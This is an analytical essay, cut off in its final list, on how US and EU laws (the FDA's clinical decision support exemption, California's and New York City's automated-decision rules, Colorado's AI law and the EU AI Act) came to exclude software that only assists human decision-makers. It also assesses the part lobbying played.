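The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. By law, a device is any machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA also applies this definition to software. *The Oversimplification of Deregulation* (Shah, 2017) traces this position to 1986, when the agency told Congress that it would treat a program sold separately from a computer as a device if the program and computer together worked as a device. After that, the agency mostly decided case by case, and developers complained that they could not predict which programs it would regulate. Regulation could be expensive, because the maker of a device may need the FDA's permission to sell it, sometimes after clinical trials.

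IBM wanted hospitals to use Watson to suggest diagnoses and rank treatments. In June 2012, IBM's chief medical scientist, Martin Kohn, told health workers at a Minnesota hospital that Watson would help them make better decisions but would not make decisions for them, according to MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* (2012). This was more than four years before IBM published its principles on augmentation.

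In October 2013 Representative Marsha Blackburn and five colleagues from both parties introduced the SOFTWARE Act, which divided health programs into "medical", "clinical" and "health" software and left only medical software under FDA regulation. Clinical and health software were programs that do not directly change the body (Center for Connected Health Policy, 2021). A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill that November, with witnesses from IBM, Qualcomm and the health-technology company McKesson. The subcommittee's chairman, Joseph Pitts, complained that the FDA was relying on its own discretion to decide which software to regulate, and that "what stands today could change tomorrow" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Examining Federal Regulation of Mobile Medical Apps and Other Health Software*, 2014). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, thought the FDA should still check apps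 that claimed to diagnose cancer or recommended a dose of radiation.

Companies and their lawyers did not all agree on the bill. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who follows medical software, argued that Congress should wait for a report on health technology that it had ordered. He pointed out that the bill went against the advice of an expert committee on high-risk decision support, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article, "Congress Must Wait for FDASIA Report"*. In early 2014 two senators introduced another bill, the PROTECT Act, to answer some of the criticism. IBM and Verizon backed it, according to The Gray Sheet's *Health IT Deregulation Bill Introduced In Senate, With Powerful Industry Backers*. Consumer groups wrote to oppose it.

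By January 2015 IBM had been lobbying for two years, arguing that Watson was not a device like a pacemaker and should not need lengthy clinical trials, according to the Star Tribune's *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (2015). Janet Marchibroda, a former IBM employee at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, thought a new House draft from Fred Upton, the committee's chairman, would probably exempt Watson completely as "health software".

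It is unclear how much IBM spent on this campaign. It spent $26.4 million on lobbying on all subjects between 2013 and June 2017, according to Fierce Healthcare (2017), and IBM says that only a fraction of that concerned health software. Fierce Biotech's *How should IBM's Jeopardy-winning Watson be regulated?* attributed all of IBM's $5 million in lobbying for 2014 to Watson, which seems unlikely because the company had many other interests in Washington.

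### "Solely" becomes "primarily"

The wording that became law came from the MEDTECH Act, which Senators Michael Bennet, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican, proposed in December 2014 and again in April 2015. The bill would have exempted decision-support software for doctors only if the doctor could independently review the basis for its recommendations. In Health Data Management's *Senate Bill Reintroduced to Limit, Clarify FDA Software Regulation*, Thompson, who had objected to the SOFTWARE Act, approved of exempting software that helps doctors without forcing them to rely on it.

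A Senate committee narrowed the exemption in April 2016. The U.S. Senate's *MEDTECH Act* (2016) prints the old and new versions of the bill together. The old version required that the maker not intend doctors to "rely solely" on the software, and the new one changed this to "rely primarily". A maker that expects doctors to follow its program nearly every time after a glance at the chart would meet the old condition but probably not the new one. The EU adopted the GDPR that same month, and its Article 22 still uses the word "solely".

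The committee also made a change that favored software makers. The 2015 bill covered software that "enables" the doctor to review its basis, while the 2016 version covers software intended "for the purpose of enabling" the review. This changed the test from what the software does to what its maker intended.

Congress put the new wording into section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, a law on medical research and drug approval that President Obama signed on December 13, 2016. Lobbyists for the medical software industry were "delighted", according to Medtech Insight's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs*.

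### The four conditions

Software that supports doctors' decisions falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four conditions. The explanations below follow the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding.

1. The maker must not intend the software to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor. Microsoft's InnerEye, which outlined tumors on scans for a doctor to correct, would have failed this condition however carefully the doctor checked its work.
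2. The software must display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's records or published clinical studies. One blood glucose result counts as medical information. A stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so it falls foul of the first condition.
3. The software must support or give recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA takes this to mean software that informs or influences a decision and is not intended "to replace or direct" the professional's judgment. Software that gives the same advice to patients is a device.
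4. The maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a particular patient.

The fourth condition does the most to separate assistance from replacement. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by identifying the patient data the software uses and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested its method. The software should also alert the doctor to anything unusual in the patient's case, such as a missing test result. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the doctor doesn't have enough time to consider this information.

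Congress kept some safeguards. The FDA can still regulate software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of devices. It can also withdraw the exemption from a program that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after giving notice and taking comments. In *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions*, the law firm Akin Gump called this process fairly cumbersome and doubted that the FDA could use it against software that was merely ineffective.

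The Senate committee's bill separately exempted administrative software, including programs that determine eligibility for health benefits, and set no condition about human review. This exemption is more relevant to insurers than to doctors.

### A sepsis alert and a list of treatments

The FDA uses two kinds of program as examples. The first might read hospital patients' records, including laboratory results and the temperatures nurses take on their rounds, and sound an alarm when it detects sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The second might read the record of a patient with kidney failure and list treatment options from published guidelines. It would name the guidelines, explain how the patient matches their criteria and note any missing data.

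| Condition | Sepsis alert | List of kidney treatments |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met, if it uses only occasional readings | Met |
| Medical information | Met | Met |
| Supports a professional | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive | Met, because it offers options |
| Independent review | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Met, because the doctor has the sources and time to read them |

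The sepsis alert is therefore a device, though the hospital can still use it once the maker meets the FDA's requirements. A doctor is just as free to ignore the alarm as to reject the treatments on the list. The exemption depends on whether the doctor has the means to decide independently. This is a much better test of whether software assists someone than asking only whether a person makes the final decision, which would have exempted both programs.

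Software that lists options is not automatically exempt either. The FDA's guidance describes two programs that rank treatments using a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program gives doctors the full studies and identifies those that best match the patient, so it is exempt. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

### The FDA changes its reading

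The FDA's first draft guidance, published in December 2017, confirmed that the exemption covered programs built on public sources, such as treatment guidelines and drug labels, but did not discuss machine learning. In a second draft in 2019, the agency planned to leave alone some other programs, such as one suggesting possible allergens, if they only informed care for conditions that were not serious. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* notes that this policy was missing from the final guidance of September 2022.

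The 2022 guidance was stricter in other ways too. It treated software as a device if it gave the doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. The FDA worried about automation bias, especially where doctors had little time. A list at least makes the doctor choose, but where only one drug suits the patient, the rule gave the maker a reason to add drugs that the doctor should not prescribe.

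The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a group of software developers, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance (Craven, *Gottlieb*, 2025). Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that Congress never wrote (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). In 2025 Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA when it wrote the first draft, argued that tools should not need review before sale if they "augment the information available to clinicians" and do not diagnose or choose treatments on their own. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, disagreed and wanted the FDA to oversee all AI tools in health care, because so little is known about how well AI works with doctors' decision-making.

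On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the guidance without first asking for public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compared the old and new versions and found these main changes:

- The FDA still considers software that gives one specific answer to be a device, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.
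- It deleted the statement that risk scores make software a device. It will now leave alone a program that predicts a patient's future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless the prediction covers only the next 24 hours.
- Makers can give doctors a more general summary of how the software works, to avoid "information overload".
- It moved its discussion of automation bias from the third condition to the fourth.

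Three weeks later, the FDA reissued the guidance to remove leftover references to urgent decisions from its explanation of the third condition. In a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that urgency still counted under the fourth condition, so the sepsis alert remains a device.

The first two changes rely on enforcement discretion, meaning the software is still legally a device but the FDA chooses not to act. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency can withdraw this leniency if it thinks that necessary. Pitts complained about the same uncertainty in 2013, and Congress passed section 3060 partly to end it.

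### Whether a doctor can check the software

The case for the exemption starts with the fact that software's advice affects a patient only if a doctor follows it, whereas a device like a pacemaker acts on the patient directly. Eric Topol, a genomics professor who had used Watson in his research, told Bloomberg in 2015 that it did not need the same regulation as traditional devices because doctors ultimately make the diagnosis. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, thought such tools should still go through clinical trials.

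Delay can also harm patients. In a 2016 white paper that Shah quotes, the developers' coalition warned that unclear rules would keep "potentially life-saving" tools from doctors. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argued in *SOFTWARE Act Will Enhance Patient Safety and Medical Innovation* (2013) that exempting low-risk software would let the FDA concentrate on riskier products. These are good arguments for programs like the kidney list. Doctors often miss or ignore warnings on drug labels, and a program that reminds them of one is useful even if imperfect. But Shah also cites studies in which frequent alerts caused more human error.

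In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, the law professors Evans and Ossorio (2018) criticize the exemption. They accept that most patients would want a doctor involved, but they doubt that doctors can check the advice of machine-learning software, which finds patterns in data without explaining them. In their hypothetical example, a program learns that cancer patients with green cars survive longer than those with red cars. Its predictions may be accurate, but a doctor could not learn anything medically useful from the reason for them. Many real predictions combine more small factors than a person can hold in mind at once.

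Evans and Ossorio also argue that the test is hard to enforce because it depends on the maker's intent, which the FDA usually judges by what the maker says about its product. A company could label its software for use only under a doctor's supervision, tell doctors to verify each recommendation, and so escape regulation even if doctors had no way to do so. They argue that the FDA doesn't have to believe an implausible claim about intent, so it could reject such a claim about software that no doctor could understand. But it would first need a standard for deciding what doctors can understand.

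A doctor who relies mainly on exempt software is using it contrary to its label. This is legal, but Evans and Ossorio warn that the doctor, not the manufacturer, is then generally liable for injuries. The American Medical Association had a similar fear when it argued that developers should be held responsible for the failures of autonomous systems. Exempt software would not count as autonomous, however, because its label would put the doctor in charge.

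Evans and Ossorio also opposed the strictest solution, which was to treat all machine-learning software as impossible to explain. They thought it would delay sophisticated programs that might beat existing guidelines, and give companies less reason to make their software easier to understand. They suggested that the FDA could limit how many variables an explanation may use, or require makers to show the output to a panel of doctors and ask whether it made sense.

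The FDA has since answered part of their criticism. In its 2026 guidance, the agency rejects a program that suggests follow-up care after a mammogram, even though the maker trained it on 100,000 cases and clearly described its purpose and users. It does so because doctors could not tell which information the program used, whether the training data resembled their own patients, or what had most influenced a recommendation. The agency is therefore prepared to look beyond the maker's stated intent. It also says that some developers may need to test whether doctors can use the explanations they are given, a weaker form of the panel Evans and Ossorio proposed.

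Still, a program's accuracy across thousands of patients doesn't show whether it is right about one of them. A doctor who reads in a summary that a model was tested at ten hospitals and was usually accurate may sensibly trust it for that reason. But that means relying on the program, which the fourth condition is supposed to prevent. The most capable machine-learning software may be able to meet the condition only as a formality, and the FDA's move toward shorter explanations makes it easier to pass off a formal review as a real one.

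### How much IBM influenced the law

IBM's campaign clearly meets the first two degrees of evidence for influence. Kohn told hospital staff that Watson would help them decide, and IBM then lobbied Congress to keep Watson from being regulated as a device.

It only partly reaches the third degree. Congress exempted software that advises doctors, but Fierce Healthcare judged that the law did not give IBM the foolproof immunity it had hoped for. To be exempt, Watson would have to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, whereas Upton's draft would probably have exempted it outright. The Senate committee's change from "solely" to "primarily" also made the exemption harder to get, so IBM either did not oppose the change or opposed it and lost.

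The evidence is stronger for the software industry as a whole. Evans and Ossorio describe section 3060 as Congress's response to an industry that feared broad regulation and pressed for clarification. Pitts told the 2013 hearing that patients and industry were asking Congress for more certainty. That comes close to the fourth degree, in which a rule-maker gives the request as the reason, but he was talking about the SOFTWARE Act, which had a different test. Congress might also have passed much of section 3060 without any lobbying, since Akin Gump found that it largely followed the FDA's existing policies. The main exception was decision support, where lobbying could have had the most effect because the FDA had not yet settled its policy.

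The 2026 revision also reaches the third degree. Developers asked the FDA to withdraw its 2022 guidance, and the agency replaced it with a more lenient version. Makary gave a reason similar to theirs, but it is hard to tell whose arguments persuaded the agency. The Trump administration was already cutting regulation in many areas, and the FDA did not take comments beforehand, so it had no objections to answer in public.

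## How US rules on automated decisions came to exclude tools that assist

In 2023 California's privacy regulator drafted rules that covered software that helps people make decisions. By July 2025 it had narrowed them to software that makes important decisions without real human involvement. Business groups had asked for a narrower rule, and the regulator cited comments like theirs as a reason for the change. New York City also narrowed a law on hiring software, but Colorado wrote the word "assists" into its law on AI.

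### Three definitions in California

In November 2020 Californians approved the California Privacy Rights Act, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The act required the agency to write rules on people's rights to get information about, and opt out of, a business's use of "automated decisionmaking technology". It did not define the term, so the agency's definition would determine which businesses the rules covered. Those businesses would have to notify people before using the technology, explain the results on request and, in many cases, offer a way to opt out.

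The California Privacy Protection Agency published its first draft rules on automated decisionmaking on November 27, 2023. The draft covered any system that processed personal information and used computation, in whole or in part, "to make or execute a decision or facilitate human decisionmaking", according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *California Privacy Protection Agency Publishes Draft Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Much office software would have met that description. IAPP's *CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked* compared the draft's reach with the broadest parts of Colorado's privacy regulations, so its breadth had some precedent.

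By March 2024 the agency had added the word "substantially". The draft reproduced in AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) covered technology that businesses use to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Software substantially facilitated a decision only if its output was "a key factor" in it. The agency's example was a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency formally proposed this wording in November 2024.

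In May 2025 the agency dropped "facilitate" from the definition, and its board unanimously adopted the new text on July 24. The new definition covers only technology that processes people's data to "replace human decision making or substantially replace human decision making" (Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner, 2025, *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*).

The word "substantially" does less here than it seems to. The agency defined "substantially replace" as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, and then set three conditions for human involvement:

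1. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output.
2. The reviewer must review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision.
3. The reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

On paper, someone who signs whatever the software recommends fails the second condition, however senior they are. The test depends on what the reviewer does, unlike the Cures Act exemption for medical software, which depends on the maker's intent.

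### One résumé tool under each definition

An employer might use software to score every résumé it receives and have a reviewer approve 400 scores in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. Hiring is one of the "significant decisions" the California rules cover, so the employer's duties depend on the definition and on how the reviewer spends those 72 seconds.

| What the reviewer does | 2023: "facilitate" | 2024: "substantially facilitate" | 2025: "substantially replace" |
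|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each score without opening the résumé | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Skims each résumé and nearly always approves the score | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Studies each résumé, but gives the score the most weight | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Decides from the résumé and treats the score as a minor point | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The 2023 draft would have covered the employer whatever the reviewer did. The 2024 draft would have covered it because the score was the main factor, almost exactly as in the agency's own example. Under the final rules, the employer could fall out of scope just by hiring more reviewers, even if the software's scores still determined the outcome of most applications.

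If a recruiter spends 72 seconds on each résumé, it is unclear whether the rules cover the employer. A practiced recruiter could skim a one-page résumé in that time, but would probably need longer to compare it with the job description and work out whether the score makes sense. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency wrote that analyzing the output "includes devoting the necessary time and resources", but it did not set a minimum time. The employer should probably treat itself as covered, though its lawyers could argue that it is not.

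The rules apply more clearly if the software also filters applicants. If 2,000 people apply and the tool passes only the 400 with the highest scores to the reviewer, nobody considers the other 1,600. Their rejections would fall within the rules even if the reviewer spent an hour on each of the 400.

For job applicants, the notice and the explanation may matter more than the opt-out, because the rules have exceptions that can let an employer use hiring software without offering an opt-out. But an applicant who gets no notice may never learn that there was a score to ask about.

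### What companies and consumer groups asked for

In a February 2025 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, whose members provide about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, asked the agency to limit the rules to significant decisions "made without human involvement" (CalChamber, 2025). It argued that the 2020 act authorized rules only about automated decisions, and that "Technologies capable of only supporting a decision do not themselves make a decision." It also wanted California to match privacy laws elsewhere, and objected that unelected officials were adopting policies that the state legislature had considered and dropped.

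CalChamber gave the example of software that flags a missing item in a benefits application so that a case manager can ask for it. It would be silly to say this software decides who gets benefits. But the example is a weaker objection to the draft CalChamber was answering than to the 2023 draft, because a missing form is not usually a key factor in whether someone qualifies.

CalChamber's own standard was easy to meet. It wrote that a decision is by definition not automated where a human "has the capability to overturn" it. The résumé reviewer could overturn any of 400 decisions a day, so the employer would avoid the rules even if the reviewer never overturned one.

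Not every company objected to the 2024 wording. Workday (2025), which sells software for managing staff and finances to more than 10,500 organizations, welcomed "substantially facilitate" because it considered the influence of an AI output on a decision "a crucial factor" in judging risk. It wanted the agency to define "key factor" and "primary factor" more clearly, or to use "principal basis" or "controlling factor" instead. Either of those terms would probably still have covered the 72-second employer. But Workday also urged the agency to consider limiting its rulemaking until the legislature had settled its own approach to AI.

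Others wanted the term clarified or narrowed. The Future of Privacy Forum asked the agency to clarify "substantially facilitate" and concentrate on the riskiest uses. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank, had "implored" the agency to narrow the definition, and later commended it for amending the rules in response to comments. BSA, a software trade association, told the agency in June 2025 that it appreciated the narrower definition and wanted it kept. Workday, a BSA member, had accepted a broader rule than the one BSA ended up defending.

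The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which also represents technology companies, asked the agency in its letter to impose duties only where a business actually makes a significant decision about someone. It also opposed a requirement to explain how the technology works, arguing that many complex models are not yet fully explainable, and suggested that "human review and rigorous testing" might reduce the risk better. Similarly, the final rules do not require an employer to explain its software to applicants if its reviewers meet the three conditions.

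By contrast, the privacy organization EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America praised the 2024 proposal but asked for a stronger definition. In comments for Consumer Reports, Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025) argued that the proposal was already too limited and that businesses had a strong incentive to exploit vague terms such as "key factor". Workday had also complained that it could not tell how much "key factor" covered.

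### The agency's reasons

In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the California Privacy Protection Agency considered it necessary to cover technology that substantially facilitates a decision as well as technology that replaces the person, because people could be harmed "when human decisionmakers significantly rely upon automated decisionmaking technologies". The European Commission had raised a similar concern while the 1995 directive was still a proposal.

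The California Privacy Protection Agency did not withdraw that argument when it later explained why it had narrowed the definition. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency calls use without human involvement a "higher-risk use" that it had decided to focus on "at this time". It made the change "in response to public comments that recommended narrowing the definition", and reasoned that doing so would simplify matters for businesses and bring California closer to other jurisdictions. It left open revisiting the question later.

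This evidence reaches the fourth degree, in which the rule-maker gives the request as its reason. CalChamber asked for rules limited to decisions made without human involvement, the next draft included that limit, and the agency said that comments asking for a narrower definition had led to the change. The agency did not name the commenters, so the evidence is stronger for business groups as a whole than for CalChamber or any other single group. CalChamber's argument was about who makes a decision and did not depend on a promise that AI would spare people's jobs. The final rules contain no such promise.

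The agency also faced pressure beyond lobbying. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped draft the 2020 act, thought the proposal went beyond the act. In November 2024 he told the board that people should not need an opt-out where a human was materially involved, and CalChamber cited his criticism in its letter. Several other states, including Delaware and Montana, already limited similar opt-outs to "solely" automated decisions, the European wording. According to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, the governor and some legislators also wrote to the agency, its first director left, and Vinhcent Le, the board member most focused on privacy, was removed. Any of these could have influenced the rules, mostly in the direction the companies wanted.

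The agency rejected some of the business groups' requests. One commenter asked it to regulate only fully automated systems, and it replied that the act was not limited to "solely" automated decisions. Others proposed that a reviewer should only have to be able to analyze the software's results "when appropriate", without reviewing each one. The agency also refused this change, which would have let the résumé reviewer approve most scores without reading them.

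Critics also asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources and receive a thorough description of how the software reaches its results. The agency did not make these changes, answering that the duty to analyze the output already covered time and resources. This reply helps applicants, but it would have helped them more in the rule itself, where personnel managers are more likely to read it.

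### Whether a regulator can measure assistance

*Lessons Learned from California's Privacy Rulemaking*, published on CCIA's policy site, the Disruptive Competition Project, reports that the final rules "adopted many suggestions from CCIA and others". The claim is fair. CCIA's letter had asked the agency to strike its rules on "extensive profiling" and to stop treating the training of a model as a use of automated decision technology, and the agency removed both from the opt-out rules. It also removed "access to", which CCIA and Workday had both criticized, from the definition of a significant decision.

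CCIA's main argument for the new definition is that no clear line separates a little help from a lot. If the law covers assistance above some level, CCIA argues, businesses cannot know whether they are breaking it, and regulators will struggle to apply it consistently. CCIA considers it simpler to ask whether the technology made the decision.

A serious problem for a test based on a "key factor" is that a recruiter who reads a résumé, sees a score of 83 and invites the applicant to an interview may not know how much the score mattered. Two recruiters could honestly give different answers about the same decision. The employer could check what recruiters decide when the score and the résumé conflict, but many employers would not have the data or the patience.

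However, the final definition also involves degrees, because somebody has to judge how much review is enough, which information is relevant and whether the reviewer really analyzed it. Several business commenters told the agency that its human-involvement requirement was too vague, and proposed replacing "relevant" information with "necessary" information. The agency had replaced one difficult judgment, about how much the software influenced a decision, with another about how much effort the reviewer made. Of the three versions, the 2023 draft was probably the easiest to apply, because almost any help from software would have counted, but it would have covered far too much.

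The new test has the practical advantage of being easier to document. An employer can control and record how long reviewers spend, what they see and whether they may overrule the software, and a regulator can ask for those records. It is much harder to record how much the software's output influenced a reviewer.

Consumer Watchdog objects that companies will claim humans monitor the software's decisions when they do so "in name only". The group also said the rules now appear to apply only where software fully replaces a person's judgment. That is too pessimistic, because a nominal sign-off does not meet the three conditions. The agency told critics that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage", because using the technology as defined without following the rules would break the law.

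Still, the employer is the first to judge whether its own reviewers are sufficiently involved. If it decides they are, it sends no notice about the software, so applicants have no reason to complain and the regulator would have to find the case some other way. Under the 2024 wording, an employer that relied heavily on scores would have had to send a notice even if its reviewers were careful, so falsely claiming careful review would not have helped it.

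Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 it is too early to know how many will claim the rules don't cover them. New York City has more experience with such claims.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation about job candidates or employees up for promotion, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

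"Substantially assist" sounds broad, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined it narrowly. Under the department's rules, a tool counts in only three situations:

- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgment.

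The employer with the 72-second reviewer ought to be covered, because the score determines the outcome of nearly every application. But the law would not apply if the employer said that its reviewers give the résumé and the score equal weight. New York's test depends on how much weight the score gets and California's on what the reviewer does, but applicants cannot see either.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for signs of compliance with the law. Only 18, fewer than 5%, had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice about the tools.

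The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that it did not outweigh their other criteria. The researchers called this "null compliance", because the law gives employers so much discretion over whether they are covered that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. Critics of California's rules told the agency that businesses had escaped Local Law 144 by pointing to minimal human involvement. That may well have happened, but the study could not show how often.

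Weak enforcement also played a part. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about the tools in roughly two years, perhaps because most applicants did not know that an employer had used one.

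The audit suggests that the narrow definition was not the only problem. A more careful look at the same 32 companies found 17 potential violations, so the city could have enforced the existing law much better. A broader definition would have made more employers publish audits only if somebody had checked. But it would also have made checking easier, because an inspector would have had to establish only that an employer used a scoring tool to help it decide, not how the employer weighed the score.

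### Colorado's "substantial factor"

Colorado's 2024 AI law used broader wording. It covered systems that make a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home, or are a "substantial factor" in making it. It defined a substantial factor as AI output that "assists in making" the decision and can alter its outcome.

The résumé tool would have met that definition however long the reviewer spent on each application, because its score would help the reviewer decide and could change the result. The law gave people a chance to appeal an adverse decision to a person where that was technically feasible, but an employer could not avoid the law by adding a careful reviewer. It would still have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination by the system and to assess the system's effects, among other duties.

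Colorado's wording never took effect. The legislature postponed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's deadline. The replacement covers technology that businesses use to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

Colorado's new wording still depends on how much the software influences a decision, as California's 2024 draft did, so a tool that only assists can be covered. Colorado will therefore face the difficulty CCIA described, and its experience should show whether a regulator can judge degrees of influence. In the meantime, an employer whose reviewers study every résumé but give the software's score the most weight would probably have to notify an applicant in Denver but not, under California's rules, one in Los Angeles.

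## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and treats systems for those uses as "high-risk". Having a person make the final decision does not by itself exempt a system from this category. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them.

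The human's role matters at two points in the act. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk rules if it does only minor or supporting work. Article 14 sets out what people overseeing the remaining systems must be able to do. The act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer. For a loan-scoring program, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

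### How the exemption entered the law

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no such exemption and classed every system on the list as high-risk. A program that sorted job applications by language could therefore have been subject to the same requirements as one that ranked the applicants.

Some national governments thought the list was too broad. In June 2022 the Czech government was about to chair the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and asked the others how to narrow the list. One option in the Council's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) was to always treat a listed system as high-risk if it made a fully automated decision. A system that gave a person information would be high-risk only if the information mattered enough to the decision to create a significant risk. To judge this, the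 paper proposed starting with European and international guidance on medical software, the field in which the US Congress had drawn a similar line in 2016.

The governments debated the paper on July 5, and the Czechs put the options with the widest support into a new draft, according to the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022). One test in the draft was whether a system's output was "purely accessory" to the person's action or decision. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* traced this approach to an OECD framework and to the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, whose ethics guidelines had put human oversight first. According to Biometric Update, a system would also be high-risk if its output took effect immediately, without human review.

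A provider would have struggled to apply the "purely accessory" test because it would have had to classify its program before selling it. The same loan program might be accessory at a lender whose officers barely look at the score and decisive at one whose officers always follow it. Member states' written comments to the Council of the EU included the objection that the test invited subjective self-assessment. The draft gave the Commission a year after the law's entry into force to specify when an output was purely accessory. The governments kept the test in the position they adopted in December 2022, as eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes.

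The European Parliament's version of June 2023 classified listed systems without regard to the human's role. According to ALLAI's *AIA Trilogue Topics*, a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk could notify the authorities and give its reasons. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported that negotiators agreed on the wording of Article 6 that October. The final text combines parts of both versions.

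| Version | When a listed system is high-risk | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Always | Nothing to decide |
| Council, 2022 | Unless its output is purely accessory and so unlikely to create a significant risk | Judges this under detailed rules from the Commission |
| Parliament, 2023 | Only if it poses a significant risk of harm | Notifies the authorities if it sees no such risk |
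| Final law, 2024 | Unless it meets one of four conditions and does not profile people | Documents its own assessment and registers the system |

### Who wanted the exemption

The options paper gives member states' doubts as the reason for narrowing the list and does not mention any company. Some of those governments may have been repeating what domestic companies had told them, but the paper does not show whether they were.

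On November 30, 2022, six days before the governments adopted their position, BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, commended the Council's decisions on classifying high-risk systems. It still thought the high-risk list was too wide and objected to leaving the test to later rules from the Commission, because companies could not plan investments while they waited. It asked for "an unequivocal way of identifying high-risk usage" in the law itself.

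The final act put the conditions into the law and reduced the Commission's role to writing guidelines and amending the conditions where the evidence supports it. This matches BusinessEurope's request, so the evidence reaches the third of the four degrees on this narrower point. The evidence does not show that BusinessEurope won the exemption, which was already in the Council's draft when BusinessEurope wrote. Its argument here was about certainty for investors, not about AI assisting people.

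Civil-society groups also wanted legal certainty, but by deleting the exemption. AlgorithmWatch's *Statement with 118 organizations*, which Amnesty International (2023) also published, called the change a "dangerous loophole", mainly because companies could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. The organizations asked legislators to restore the Commission's original approach.

The Parliament's legal office also criticized the exemption, but the leading members kept it, according to Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns*. Press reports called the criticism a legal opinion, but the Parliament told a member of the public who requested it that its Legal Service had not issued a formal one. Schmalenberger (2023) reports in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* that the document was an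 informal "non-paper" dated October 13. Even a formal opinion would not have bound the legislators.

As critics pointed out, the provider is the first to decide whether its own system is exempt. Someone has to apply any scope rule first, though, and it matters more whether others can check the decision. The final act makes this easier than New York City's hiring law, under which outsiders could not tell whether an employer that disclosed nothing was complying. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

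### The four conditions and the profiling exception

Under the final text, published in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies only if its provider intends it for one of four kinds of work. The examples below come from the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles.

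1. **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications.
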